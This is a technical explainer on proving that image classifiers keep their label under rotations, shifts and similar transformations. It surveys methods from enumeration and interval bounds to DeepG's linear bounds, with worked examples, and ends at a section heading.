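# Certified robustness of image classifiers to rotations, translations and other geometric transformations

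## What it means to certify a classifier against a rotation or a shift

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label, such as a digit, an animal or a type of road sign, from a fixed list. A geometric transformation moves the content of an image without changing what it depicts. Rotation and translation (shift) are the most familiar cases, and the literature also covers scaling and shearing. A geometric certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label under every transformation in a continuous range, for example every rotation between −10 and +10 degrees, including the angles nobody tested. Much of the demand comes from safety-critical uses. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want such proofs for networks that detect runways during landing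 (*Certified geometric robustness*, 2026).

Small rotations and shifts often fool ordinary classifiers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, trying 775 combinations per image. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under every combination. By that count, accuracy fell from 99 to 26 percent on the handwritten digits of MNIST, from 93 to 3 percent on the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, and from 76 to 31 percent on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, reported that shifting a pattern by one pixel can greatly change a convolutional network's output.

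Newer networks do better but are not yet safe. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) searched for the worst one-pixel shift of the crop window on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, kept its label on 86.45 percent of images, and DINOv2, a newer, far more heavily trained model, did so on 93.45 percent.

Testing more angles cannot prove that a classifier is right at every angle in an interval, since any interval contains infinitely many. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled ImageNet classifiers and found them scattered in separate patches, so a network that is right at 4 degrees and at 5 degrees may still be wrong in between. They also found that gradient-based search, the standard way to look for harmful pixel noise, often misses harmful rotations and shifts. It left a CIFAR10 network at 63 percent accuracy, while the plain grid brought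 it down to 3 percent, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Even perfect behaviour on the grid may not carry over to the points between. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested a network designed to keep the same label under whole-pixel shifts in which columns leaving on one side re-enter on the other. Under random half-pixel shifts, it kept its label on only 94.0 percent of images.

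### From an angle to an image

A proof needs an exact definition of the transformed image. The *transformation parameter* is the number or numbers that specify the transformation, such as an angle or a horizontal and a vertical shift. The *attack range* is the interval or box of parameters over which the label must stay the same. This section uses the coordinates from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022), with the origin at the centre of the image, $u$ increasing to the right, $v$ increasing upwards, and neighbouring pixels one unit apart.

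Software builds the new image backwards. For each output pixel $(u, v)$ it applies the inverse of the transformation and finds the point of the original image from which that pixel should take its value. Pushing the old pixels forward instead would leave holes in the new image. Cohen and colleagues list the inverse maps:

| Transformation | Parameter | Source point of output pixel $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|
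| Rotation | angle $\theta$ | $(u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta,\; -u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta)$ |
| Translation | shifts $a$, $b$ | $(u - a,\; v - b)$ |
| Scaling | factor $\lambda$ | $(u/\lambda,\; v/\lambda)$ |
| Shearing | factor $m$ | $(u - mv,\; v)$ |

For a combination, such as scaling followed by rotation, the inverse maps apply in the opposite order.

The source point usually falls between pixels. *Bilinear interpolation*, which nearly all the work on certificates assumes, then takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If $x_{m,n}$ is the value of the pixel at $(u_m, v_n)$, the value at a point $(u, v)$ is

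$$I(u,v)=\sum_{m,n} x_{m,n}\cdot\max(0,\,1-|u-u_m|)\cdot\max(0,\,1-|v-v_n|).$$

Every pixel a full unit or more away, horizontally or vertically, has weight zero, which is why at most four remain.

If a 3-by-3 image is rotated counterclockwise by 30 degrees about its middle pixel at (0, 0), the output pixel at (1, 0) has its source at $(\cos 30°, -\sin 30°)$, about (0.87, −0.50). Suppose the four pixels around that point have the values 0.2 at (0, 0), 1.0 at (1, 0), 0.6 at (0, −1) and 0.0 at (1, −1), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Their weights are 0.067, 0.433, 0.067 and 0.433, so the pixel at (1, 0) changes from pure white to 0.067 × 0.2 + 0.433 × 1.0 + 0.067 × 0.6 + 0.433 × 0.0, or about 0.49.

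A *pixel curve* gives the value of one output pixel as a function of the transformation parameter, here the angle. Most of the difficulty of certification comes from the shape of these curves. They are continuous because the source point moves continuously and the interpolation formula has no jumps. They are also smooth while the source point stays inside one square of the grid, but when it crosses a grid line, a different set of pixels enters the average and the slope can change abruptly. In the example, this happens at angle zero, where the source point sits exactly on the white pixel at (1, 0). The pixel below it is black. If the one above is black too, turning the image either way mixes in black, and the curve has a sharp peak at zero, rising at 1 per radian on one side and falling at the same rate on the other.

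Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, give an exact formula for this kink. Let $x_0$ be a pixel's value and $x_-$ and $x_+$ the values of its two neighbours along one axis. If the source point moves a distance $t$ towards $x_+$, with $|t| < 1$, the value changes by

$$t\cdot\frac{x_+-x_-}{2}\;+\;\frac{|t|}{2}\,\bigl(x_+-2x_0+x_-\bigr).$$

The first term is an ordinary slope. The second, with its absolute value, is the kink, and it vanishes only when the pixel equals the average of its neighbours. For a white pixel between two black ones, the formula gives a change of $-|t|$, so moving a tenth of a pixel in either direction lowers its brightness by a tenth. Bounja and Sakat do not certify networks, but they conclude that the effect of combined transformations is not the sum of their separate effects, even for very small motions. For example,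 if a rotation moves a source point 0.3 pixels to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels to the left, the point stays in place, but adding the two kink terms counts 0.6 pixels of movement.

A pixel curve can also bend considerably between its kinks. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues tracked one pixel of a rotating MNIST digit. Its value was 0.98 at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and 0.92 at 0.4 radians, but only 0.44 at 0.7 radians (40 degrees). Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has its own curve.

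### The condition on the margin

A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest one. Write $g(\theta)$ for the image transformed with parameter $\theta$, $f_i$ for the score of label $i$, $c$ for the true label and $B$ for the attack range. The difference between the score of the true label and that of another label is the *margin*, and the property to prove is that no margin reaches zero anywhere in the range:

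$$f_c(g(\theta)) - f_i(g(\theta)) > 0\quad\text{for all }\theta\in B\text{ and all } i\neq c.$$

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) instead require the classifier to give the transformed image the same label as the original. The two conditions are equivalent when the classifier labels the original correctly.

In the space of all possible images, the set of images $g(\theta)$ is a curve for a rotation and a surface for a shift in two directions, and no simple formula describes either shape. Deterministic methods therefore enclose the set in a larger region that has a simple description. They may give each pixel a fixed lower and upper limit (*interval bounds*) or limits that vary linearly with the parameter (a *linear relaxation*). Usually they also cut the attack range into small pieces and treat each piece separately (*splitting*). The enclosure must be *sound*, meaning that it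 includes every image the transformation can produce. It is allowed to contain extra images and nearly always does.

The large existing literature on certificates for small pixel changes does not cover rotations and shifts, because even a slight movement of the image can change pixels by a large amount. Those certificates allow every pixel to change independently, but only by a small amount. If an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted by one pixel, every pixel changes by the full range. A certificate that tolerates changes of that size would have to cover every possible image, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label could have it. Even a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes every pixel of the pattern by a tenth of the range. Photographs are less extreme, but the same thing happens along their edges. Durand, Gariel and colleagues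 (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, acknowledge that a large enough allowance would contain all the transformed images. It would also contain so many other images that the resulting bounds are useless.

Training a network to withstand pixel noise does not reliably help against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found that such a network had 1 percent accuracy on their grid of these transformations, compared with 26 percent for an ordinary network. On CIFAR10 it did only slightly better than the ordinary one, with 6 percent against 3 percent.

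### How a network verifier works, and what its failure means

Once there is an enclosing region, a *network verifier* tries to prove that the network gives every image in it the same label. Each layer of a typical network forms weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest verifiers keep only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, so they ignore how neurons depend on each other. If one neuron has the value $t$ and another $1-t$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2. DeepPoly and CROWN, two verifiers that much of the work on geometric certificates relies on, instead keep for each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of earlier neurons. This lets them handle weighted sums without losing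 precision, so they get exactly 1 in this example. At a ReLU whose input $z$ may lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $h$, they bound the output from above by the straight line $h(z-l)/(h-l)$ and from below by another line, for instance 0 or $z$. The verifier substitutes these bounds into one another, from the last layer back to the first, to get a linear lower bound on each margin in terms of the input. It then computes the lowest value of that bound over the enclosing region, and the proof is complete if this value is positive for every wrong label.

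A negative lower bound leaves the property undecided, as Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. If the true smallest margin is 0.4 and the looseness of the bounds adds up to 0.6, the verifier returns −0.2 for a safe image. Some of the looseness comes from the ReLU lines and some from images in the enclosure that no rotation produces. For an MNIST network and rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, Cohen and colleagues certified 86 of 100 test images when they cut the range into pieces of 6 degrees, and 98 when they cut it into pieces of 1 degree. The network was the same in both runs, so at least 12 of the images left uncertified in the first run were safe. Showing that an attack exists requires finding an angle at which the label is wrong.

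### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

A proof of this kind gives a *deterministic* guarantee, which holds with certainty for the network itself and does not change how fast the network runs. A second family of methods gives *probabilistic* guarantees, which cover a *smoothed classifier* built from the base network rather than the base network itself. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base network gives most often under random noise on the pixels or on the transformation parameter. If one label wins by a wide enough majority, a theorem ensures that a limited transformation cannot change the result. The majority cannot be computed exactly, so these methods estimate it from a large number of random samples, and the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

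Yang and colleagues, who build deterministic certificates, concede that smoothing scales to larger datasets but doubt that it suffices for uses such as autonomous driving, since it may declare a range of transformations safe when it is not. They also object that a smoothed classifier may have to evaluate its base network up to 10,000 times for one image. This second problem seems more serious because it recurs with every prediction, whereas a user can make the probability of a false certificate very low by drawing more samples when certifying. However, deterministic certification is of little use for a network so large that no verifier can finish the proof.

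### Scores, borders and test images

Papers report their results in several percentages that are easy to confuse. Suppose a network correctly labels 180 of 200 untransformed test images, and the verifier certifies 135 of those 180. The network's *clean accuracy* is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent, and its *certified accuracy* is 135 out of 200, or 67.5 percent. The *certified share*, which leaves out the images that the network got wrong from the start, is 135 out of 180, or 75 percent. Certified accuracy always equals clean accuracy times certified share. If an attack also finds a harmful angle for 20 of the 180 images, another 25 are neither certified nor shown to fail, so the network's true accuracy under the worst transformation is between 67.5 and 80 percent.

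Balunović and colleagues discard misclassified images and so report the certified share, while Cohen and colleagues divide by all images, but both label the column "Certified (%)". For an MNIST network that classified 98 of 100 images correctly, the same 86 certified images give a certified share of 87.8 percent and a certified accuracy of 86.0 percent. The gap can be much larger when the network is less accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 19.4 percent under slight shearing for a network with a clean accuracy of 27.3 percent, which is equivalent to a certified share of 71 percent.

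A certificate also depends on the *padding*, the rule for filling pixels that have no source in the original image. Rotating a square image leaves such pixels at the corners, and shifting it to the right leaves a strip of them on the left. Balunović and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use black (zero) padding by default. Other rules repeat the border pixels, mirror the image at its edge, or wrap it around in a cyclic shift. None of these quite matches a real camera, which brings new scenery into view when it turns. Shifman and Weiss imitate this by cropping from a slightly larger photograph, and their results show how much the padding can matter. A network designed to be fully consistent under cyclic shifts kept its label on 97.3 percent of images under the worst realistic shift of one pixel, and on 87.7 percent when the shift could reach nine pixels.

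Ordinary classifiers remain fragile even when padding keeps the whole image in the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas and retrained their networks on these images, but a standard CIFAR10 network's accuracy still fell from 92 to 7 percent on their grid. They also found that accuracy dropped markedly when the padding rule used in testing differed from the one used in training. A proof that assumes black corners therefore does not establish robustness with mirrored ones.

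Most deterministic results concern MNIST (28 by 28 pixels, grey), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR10 (32 by 32, colour), with Tiny ImageNet as a recent addition. Smoothing methods also report results on full ImageNet. Yang and colleagues have certified a network that outputs a number from driving images, so the certificate gives a range that the output cannot leave. Because deterministic proofs were slow for years, many papers certify only 100 test images. A score near 50 percent on 100 images has a standard error of 5 points, so small differences between papers that used different images mean little. Papers often state shifts in pixels, which makes them hard to compare across datasets, because three pixels are 11 percent of the width of an MNIST image but little more than 1 percent of the width of an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 pixels.

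## Enumerating shifts and bounding each pixel by an interval, 2017 to 2019

An interval of angles contains infinitely many rotations, but some rules for filling pixels produce only finitely many distinct images from them. One is *nearest-neighbour sampling*, which is cruder than bilinear interpolation and copies the original pixel closest to the source point. Each pixel curve is then a staircase that stays flat while the source point is closest to one pixel and jumps when another becomes the closest. There are finitely many jumps in all, and the whole image stays the same between one jump and the next. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, used this fact to build VeriVis, which runs a classifier on every distinct image in the attack range.

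### Finding and counting the images

Shifts are the easy case, because rounding turns every shift into a whole number of pixels. For shifts of up to $k$ pixels each way there are $2k+1$ horizontal positions and as many vertical ones, so the number of images is $(2k+1)^2$. That makes 25 images for two pixels and 441 for ten. (Pei and colleagues give 400 for ten pixels, apparently leaving out one position in each direction.)

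For rotations, VeriVis must first find the angles at which the image changes, which Pei and colleagues call *critical parameter values*. As the angle grows, the source point of each output pixel travels along a circle around the centre of the image. It becomes closest to a different pixel when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. If the point starts at $(u,v)$ and crosses such a line at $(u',v')$, the rotation angle at that moment is

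$$\theta=\arccos\frac{uu'+vv'}{u^2+v^2}.$$

The program collects these angles for all pixels, drops those outside the attack range and sorts the rest.

When a 3-by-3 image rotates counterclockwise from 0 to 90 degrees, the source point of the output pixel at (1, 0) starts on that pixel and moves downwards. At 30 degrees it becomes closest to the corner pixel at (1, −1), and at 60 degrees to the pixel at (0, −1). The source points of the corner pixels switch to a new closest pixel at 24.3 and 65.7 degrees, and by symmetry no other pixel adds a switching angle. These four angles divide the quarter turn into five intervals, and the rotated image stays the same within each. Every angle is therefore covered by one test per interval and one at each switching angle, where the result depends on how the software rounds ties.

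Larger images have far more critical angles. Between −2 and 2 degrees, the source point of a pixel in a 224-by-224 image crosses about eight halfway lines on average. The image has 50,176 pixels, and the four pixels in each symmetric group share the same angles, so the total should be about 98,000. Pei and colleagues report a maximum of 95,496. A wider image has more pixels and longer arcs, so the count grows roughly with the cube of the width. At 299 pixels it reaches 225,552.

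On a laptop with one graphics card, VeriVis took 8.6 seconds to check a single photograph on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, for shifts of up to ten pixels, and about 12 minutes for rotations of up to 2 degrees. Checking every combination of the 441 shifts and 95,496 rotations would mean running the network on 42 million images, which would take nearly three days at VeriVis's 5.9 milliseconds per image for this network.

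Enumeration always either clears every image or finds one that fails. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so Pei and colleagues could run some of their simpler checks on commercial image-recognition services. Over ten photographs, an average of about 25,300 distinct rotations within 2 degrees changed VGG-19's label, more than a quarter of the maximum number of such rotations. Pei and colleagues do not report how many photographs passed for shifts or rotations. For reflections, which produce only three images, 32.8 percent of 100,000 ImageNet test photographs kept their label on the smaller network MobileNet.

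Enumeration doesn't work with bilinear interpolation because pixel values change continuously with the rotation angle. Even a turn of a millionth of a degree can alter many pixels slightly, so no finite list contains all the resulting images. Rounding brightness to 256 levels would make the list finite again, but much longer, and the certificates in this literature assume unrounded values.

Whole-pixel shifts remain easy under either rule, since their source points land exactly on pixels. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, enumerated them in about a second or less for most networks. On average, they could certify shifts of 4.1 to 5.5 pixels for MNIST networks and 2.8 to 4.5 pixels for CIFAR10 networks. Li and colleagues later compared smoothing with enumeration on shifts. A whole-pixel certificate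 does not cover half-pixel shifts, which Michaeli and Soudry found can still change the label.

*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) takes another exact approach. It encodes the transformation and the network together as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether a ReLU is active. A solver then either finds a harmful transformation or proves that none exists. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), Singh, Gehr and colleagues pointed out that exact verifiers of that period could not handle more than a few hundred neurons. They used their own inexact verifier, DeepPoly, for the first proofs of robustness to rotation with interpolation between pixels.

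### From an interval of angles to a box of images

Singh and colleagues used interval arithmetic to compute the enclosing region for DeepPoly. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, and carries out each step so that the result contains every possible value. Here the input is an interval of angles and the output is an interval for each pixel. Together, the pixel intervals form a *box* in the space of images.

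For example, the 3-by-3 image from the previous section can be rotated by any angle between 20 and 40 degrees. The output pixel at (1, 0) has its source at $(\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$. Over this range, the cosine lies between 0.766 and 0.940 and the sine between 0.342 and 0.643, so the source point lies in a small rectangle. The bilinear weight of the white pixel at (1, 0) is $\cos\theta\,(1-\sin\theta)$, which lies between 0.766 × 0.357 = 0.274 and 0.940 × 0.658 = 0.618. Similarly, the weight of the pixel at (0, 0) lies between 0.022 and 0.154, and that of the pixel at (0, −1) between 0.021 and 0.150. The fourth pixel is black and adds nothing. Multiplying these weights by the pixel values 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6 and adding the results gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.74.

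The true value falls from 0.64 at 20 degrees to 0.38 at 40 degrees. The interval is sound but about 1.7 times as wide as necessary, because interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent. The upper limit of 0.74 combines the white pixel's weight at 20 degrees with the weight that the pixel at (0, −1) has at 40 degrees, and no single angle gives both.

This calculation uses ordinary bilinear weights, as Yang and colleagues do. Singh and colleagues instead made a pixel's weight fall with its straight-line distance from the source point, and divided the weights by their sum. They also tightened the bounds in two ways. If the source point could lie in several grid squares, they computed an interval for each square and joined the results. They then cut off any part of the interval darker than the darkest pixel being averaged or brighter than the brightest, since a weighted average cannot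 fall outside that range.

### Why boxes fail, and what splitting costs

Even with the tightest possible interval for every pixel, a box can be too large. Suppose that two pixels, like the two neurons in the previous section, take the values $t$ and $1-t$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and that the margin is their sum minus 0.5. The true margin is always 0.5, but the box also contains the image in which both pixels are 0, where the margin is −0.5. A better network verifier would not help, because the box contains an image that the network gets wrong, even though no value of $t$ produces that image.

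Splitting the range of $t$ removes such images. If $t$ runs only from 0 to 1/3, the first pixel is at least 0 and the second at least 2/3, so the margin is at least 1/6. The other two thirds of the range give the same bound, so the three proofs together cover the whole range. With $n$ equal pieces, the bound is $0.5-1/n$.

Errors add up across pixels. If the margin is the sum of 392 such pairs (784 pixels, as in an MNIST image) minus 391.5, the true margin is still 0.5, but the bound is $0.5-392/n$, so a proof takes at least 785 pieces. Real networks do not weight all pixels equally, so this is only an illustration. With bilinear interpolation, enough splitting always succeeds in principle if the network's margin is positive over the whole range, because the boxes shrink towards single images.

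Computing a box takes much less time than running the verifier on it, so Singh and colleagues cut the attack range into batches and each batch into finer pieces. They computed a box for every piece, and for each batch they passed the verifier only the smallest box containing all of its pieces' boxes. In the 3-by-3 example, separate intervals for 20 to 30 and 30 to 40 degrees combine into one from 0.32 to 0.68, which is tighter than the 0.29 to 0.74 from a single calculation over 20 to 40 degrees.

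They tested this on one MNIST image of the digit 3 and a network with 610 hidden neurons, for all rotations between −45 and 65 degrees. They also allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.001 before the rotation. They report four attempts:

| Batches | Fine pieces per batch | Time for the boxes | Time for the verifier | Proof found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
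| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

As in the two-pixel example, the second attempt failed because the single box contained too many images that no rotation produces, even though 10,000 fine pieces made it close to the tightest possible box. The third attempt used batches of half a degree and failed because the interval arithmetic was too loose even over so short a range. The successful proof took eight minutes and 66,000 fine pieces for one digit, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does. Balunović and colleagues later measured a certified share of 7.1 percent with interval bounds and 87.8 percent with linear bounds for MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees.

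Splitting each of $d$ transformation parameters into $m$ pieces produces $m^d$ boxes, and verification time grows in proportion to the number of boxes, so it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At the 1.5 seconds per box that the verifier took in the successful attempt, verifying a single image with 20 pieces per parameter would take 30 seconds for a rotation alone. A shift in two directions would require 400 boxes and ten minutes. Adding rotation to the shift would raise this to 8,000 boxes and more than three hours, and adding scaling as well would raise it to 160,000 boxes and almost three days.

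### Writing the rotation as layers of the network

A box discards the information that all the pixels depend on the same angle. Mohapatra and colleagues tried to keep that information with Semantify-NN, which expresses the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier. The combined network takes only the angle as input. The extra layers produce the rotated image, using the original pixel values as constants, and the classifier then labels it. A verifier designed for small pixel changes can therefore treat the angle like a single noisy pixel.

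For rotation, the new layers contain one function for every pair of an original and an output pixel, which gives the original pixel's weight in the output pixel at each angle. Mohapatra and colleagues used the same distance-based weights as Singh and colleagues. Each function is zero at most angles and rises to as much as 1 over a very narrow range. The verifier must enclose the function between two straight lines, which lie far from it even over a range of 2 degrees. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that good results on MNIST and CIFAR10 would take about 40,000 separate pieces.

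They also proved that some splitting is unavoidable. If a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. In their example, the average of two images of a 3 looks like an 8. A good classifier should label that average as an 8, so no such verifier can certify both 3s in one pass. The argument applies to any method that bounds the whole network by linear functions of the image, however tightly it encloses the pixels.

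They introduced *implicit splitting* to reduce the computation. At every layer, the program computes each neuron's range separately for each fine piece, then uses the lowest and highest values over all the pieces to build one set of linear bounds. Building and combining these bounds takes the most computation, and the program now does it once for all the fine pieces instead of once for each. In a test on ten MNIST images with ordinary pieces of half a degree, the average certified angle was 0 without implicit splitting, 40 degrees with five fine pieces in each ordinary one, and 50 degrees with eight. With ordinary pieces of 3 degrees, the average was still 0 with ten fine pieces and reached 30 degrees with twenty. Very wide pieces thus remain hard to certify, as one would expect from the averaging argument.

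The main experiments used 200 test images per network and ordinary pieces of half a degree, each with 100 implicit pieces, so the finest pieces were 0.005 degrees wide. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs. All values are average angles in degrees:

| Network | Certified, no splitting | Certified, 10 implicit pieces only | Certified, full splitting | Smallest harmful angle found on a grid |
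|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (2 layers) | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected (5 layers) | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
| GTSRB, fully connected (4 layers) | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

Without splitting, the extra layers achieve almost nothing. With full splitting, the certified angles on MNIST and GTSRB come close to the angles at which the grid search found a failure, leaving few angles undecided. On CIFAR10 the gap averages more than 20 degrees, and the networks may or may not be safe at angles within it.

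These angles are less impressive than they look, because Mohapatra and colleagues chose one wrong label at random for each image and certified only that the network would not prefer that label to its original one. The margin condition from the previous section must hold for every wrong label, and it can first fail at a much smaller angle. An average is also a poor guide to how many images are safe at a given angle. A mean of 46 degrees could come from every image being safe up to 46 degrees, or from half being safe up to 90 and the rest only up to 2.

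Mohapatra and colleagues described their framework as more general and efficient than the linear bounds that Balunović and colleagues published the same year. It does also cover changes of hue, saturation and lightness, but it is narrower for geometric transformations. Yang and colleagues point out that rotation is the only transformation with interpolation that it handles, and that it is less precise for rotation than the linear bounds.

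## DeepG: linear bounds for a whole transformation, 2019

Interval arithmetic and Semantify-NN both bound a rotation one operation at a time, from the sine and cosine through the source point and the interpolation weights to the finished pixel. Each operation loosens the bounds that the next one starts from. DeepG, built by Balunović and colleagues at ETH Zurich, avoids this by treating the whole chain as a single function of the transformation parameter. It computes a pixel's exact value at sampled parameters, fits one line below these values and another above them, and shifts each line far enough to bound the pixel's value over the whole parameter range.

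A single interpolation weight shows the difference. Suppose a source point crosses one square of the grid diagonally, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so that its coordinates are $t$ and $1-t$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The pixel at (1, 1) then has the weight $t(1-t)$, which never exceeds 0.25. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that both factors lie between 0 and 1, so it gives an upper limit of 1. A linear bound for products does better, but it must hold for every pair of factors in that range, including 1 times 1, so it cannot be lower than 0.5 at the midpoint. Bounding $t(1-t)$ directly as a function of $t$ gives 0.25.

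The chain can also end with a change of contrast and brightness, which turns an interpolated value $\xi$ into $\alpha\xi+\beta$. Then $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also transformation parameters, like an angle or a shift. Singh and colleagues had verified only rotation. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the DeepG paper, called it "apparently the first paper" to verify non-trivial combinations of geometric transformations.

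### The line DeepG looks for

Write $p(\theta)$ for the value of one output pixel, where $\theta$ stands for all the transformation parameters together. DeepG first splits the attack range, then looks for bounds on each piece $h$ separately. A lower bound has the form $b+w\cdot\theta$, which is a line if there is one parameter and a plane if there are two. The best one has the smallest average gap to the pixel curve:

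$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac{1}{V}\int_{h}\bigl(p(\theta)-b-w\cdot\theta\bigr)\,d\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad b+w\cdot\theta\le p(\theta)\ \text{ for all }\theta\in h,$$

where $V$ is the length, area or volume of the piece. The upper bound solves the mirror-image problem. Every pixel has its own pair of problems, so a computer can work on many pixels in parallel.

The integral is hard to compute exactly because it runs over a curve with kinks and bends, and the condition is hard to check exactly because it covers infinitely many parameter values. DeepG approximates both using a finite sample of parameter values, then corrects for the error this introduces.

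### Fitting a line under the samples

In the first step, DeepG draws parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ at random from the piece and computes the pixel value at each. It then solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(p(\theta_i)-b-w\cdot\theta_i\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad b+w\cdot\theta_i\le p(\theta_i)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N.$$

The sampled values are fixed, so the only unknowns are $w$ and $b$, which appear without squares or products. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The average gap equals the average sampled value minus the height of the line at the average sampled parameter. Since the average sampled value is fixed, minimizing the average gap means finding the line that is highest at that parameter while staying below all the samples.

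Balunović and colleagues work through this for the MNIST pixel described in the first section, rotated by any angle between 0 and $\pi/4$ radians (45 degrees). They draw five angles:

| Angle $\theta$ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line, $1.07-0.9\,\theta$ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Sound line, $0.97-0.9\,\theta$ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

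The fitted line passes through the first and last samples and below the other three, but it is not yet a valid lower bound. At angle zero, which was not sampled, its value is 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1.

### Bounding the worst violation

The second step measures how far the line rises above the pixel curve anywhere in the piece. If $b'$ and $w'$ are the fitted coefficients, the violation is

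$$f(\theta)=b'+w'\cdot\theta-p(\theta),$$

and DeepG needs an upper limit on its largest value. It gets one from a Lipschitz constant, a limit $L$ on how fast $f$ can change. In a segment of width $d$ with midpoint $m$, no point is further than $d/2$ from the midpoint, so

$$f(\theta)\le f(m)+\tfrac{1}{2}L\,d.$$

With several parameters, the segment becomes a box and each parameter contributes its own term $\tfrac12 L_i d_i$.

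A single segment covering the whole piece usually gives a poor limit, so DeepG refines the limit by splitting the segment. It keeps a list of segments, repeatedly takes the one with the highest upper limit, splits it and evaluates $f$ at the new midpoints. It drops every segment whose upper limit is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the largest value of $f$ found so far, and stops when none are left. A NeurIPS reviewer recognised this as branch-and-bound, a standard optimisation technique.

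Suppose the violation in the pixel example changes by at most 2 per radian. At 0.4 radians it is 0.71 − 0.92 = −0.21, so between 0.3 and 0.5 radians it is at most −0.21 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.01. One evaluation is therefore enough to prove that the line stays below the curve on that whole interval. Near angle zero, where the line is too high, the program has to keep splitting the range into smaller segments. With a tolerance of 0.02, it can stop once the segments are 0.02 radians wide, or about 1 degree.

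To find $L$, DeepG differentiates the chain of operations automatically and bounds the derivatives with interval arithmetic. The looseness of interval arithmetic does less harm here than in the previous section. If $L$ is twice as large as necessary, the search needs narrower segments and takes longer, but its answer is still within $\varepsilon$ of the true maximum. Kinks in the pixel curve cause no difficulty either, because a Lipschitz constant has to cover the slopes on both sides of a kink but doesn't require a slope at the kink itself.

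Balunović and colleagues sped up the search in two ways. If the bounds on the slope show that $f$ only rises or only falls along some parameter within a box, its maximum must lie on one face of the box, and the program discards the rest. When the program cuts a box, it chooses the side with the largest product of length and slope limit, rather than always the longest side, so that it does not waste cuts on a long side along which the pixel barely changes.

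### Shifting the line, and why the result is sound

For the pixel in the example, the search returns a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so the true maximum is at most 0.10. The third step lowers the line by that amount, from $1.07-0.9\,\theta$ to $0.97-0.9\,\theta$. In general, if the search returns $v$, then $f(\theta)\le v+\varepsilon$ everywhere in the piece, and rearranging this gives

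$$b'-v-\varepsilon+w'\cdot\theta\;\le\;p(\theta)\quad\text{for all }\theta\in h.$$

The argument does not depend on how DeepG chose the samples. An unlucky draw produces a badly placed line that needs a larger shift, but the shifted line is still sound. The guarantee is therefore deterministic, even though DeepG samples at random. The released code, *DeepG* from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, includes a setting for testing the finished bounds at extra sampled points as a sanity check.

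The sloping line is a much tighter lower limit than a constant. The pixel's value is 0.44 at 0.7 radians, so no sound constant can exceed 0.44. The sound line is at 0.62 in the middle of the piece, at 0.39 radians.

### How close the lines come to the best possible ones

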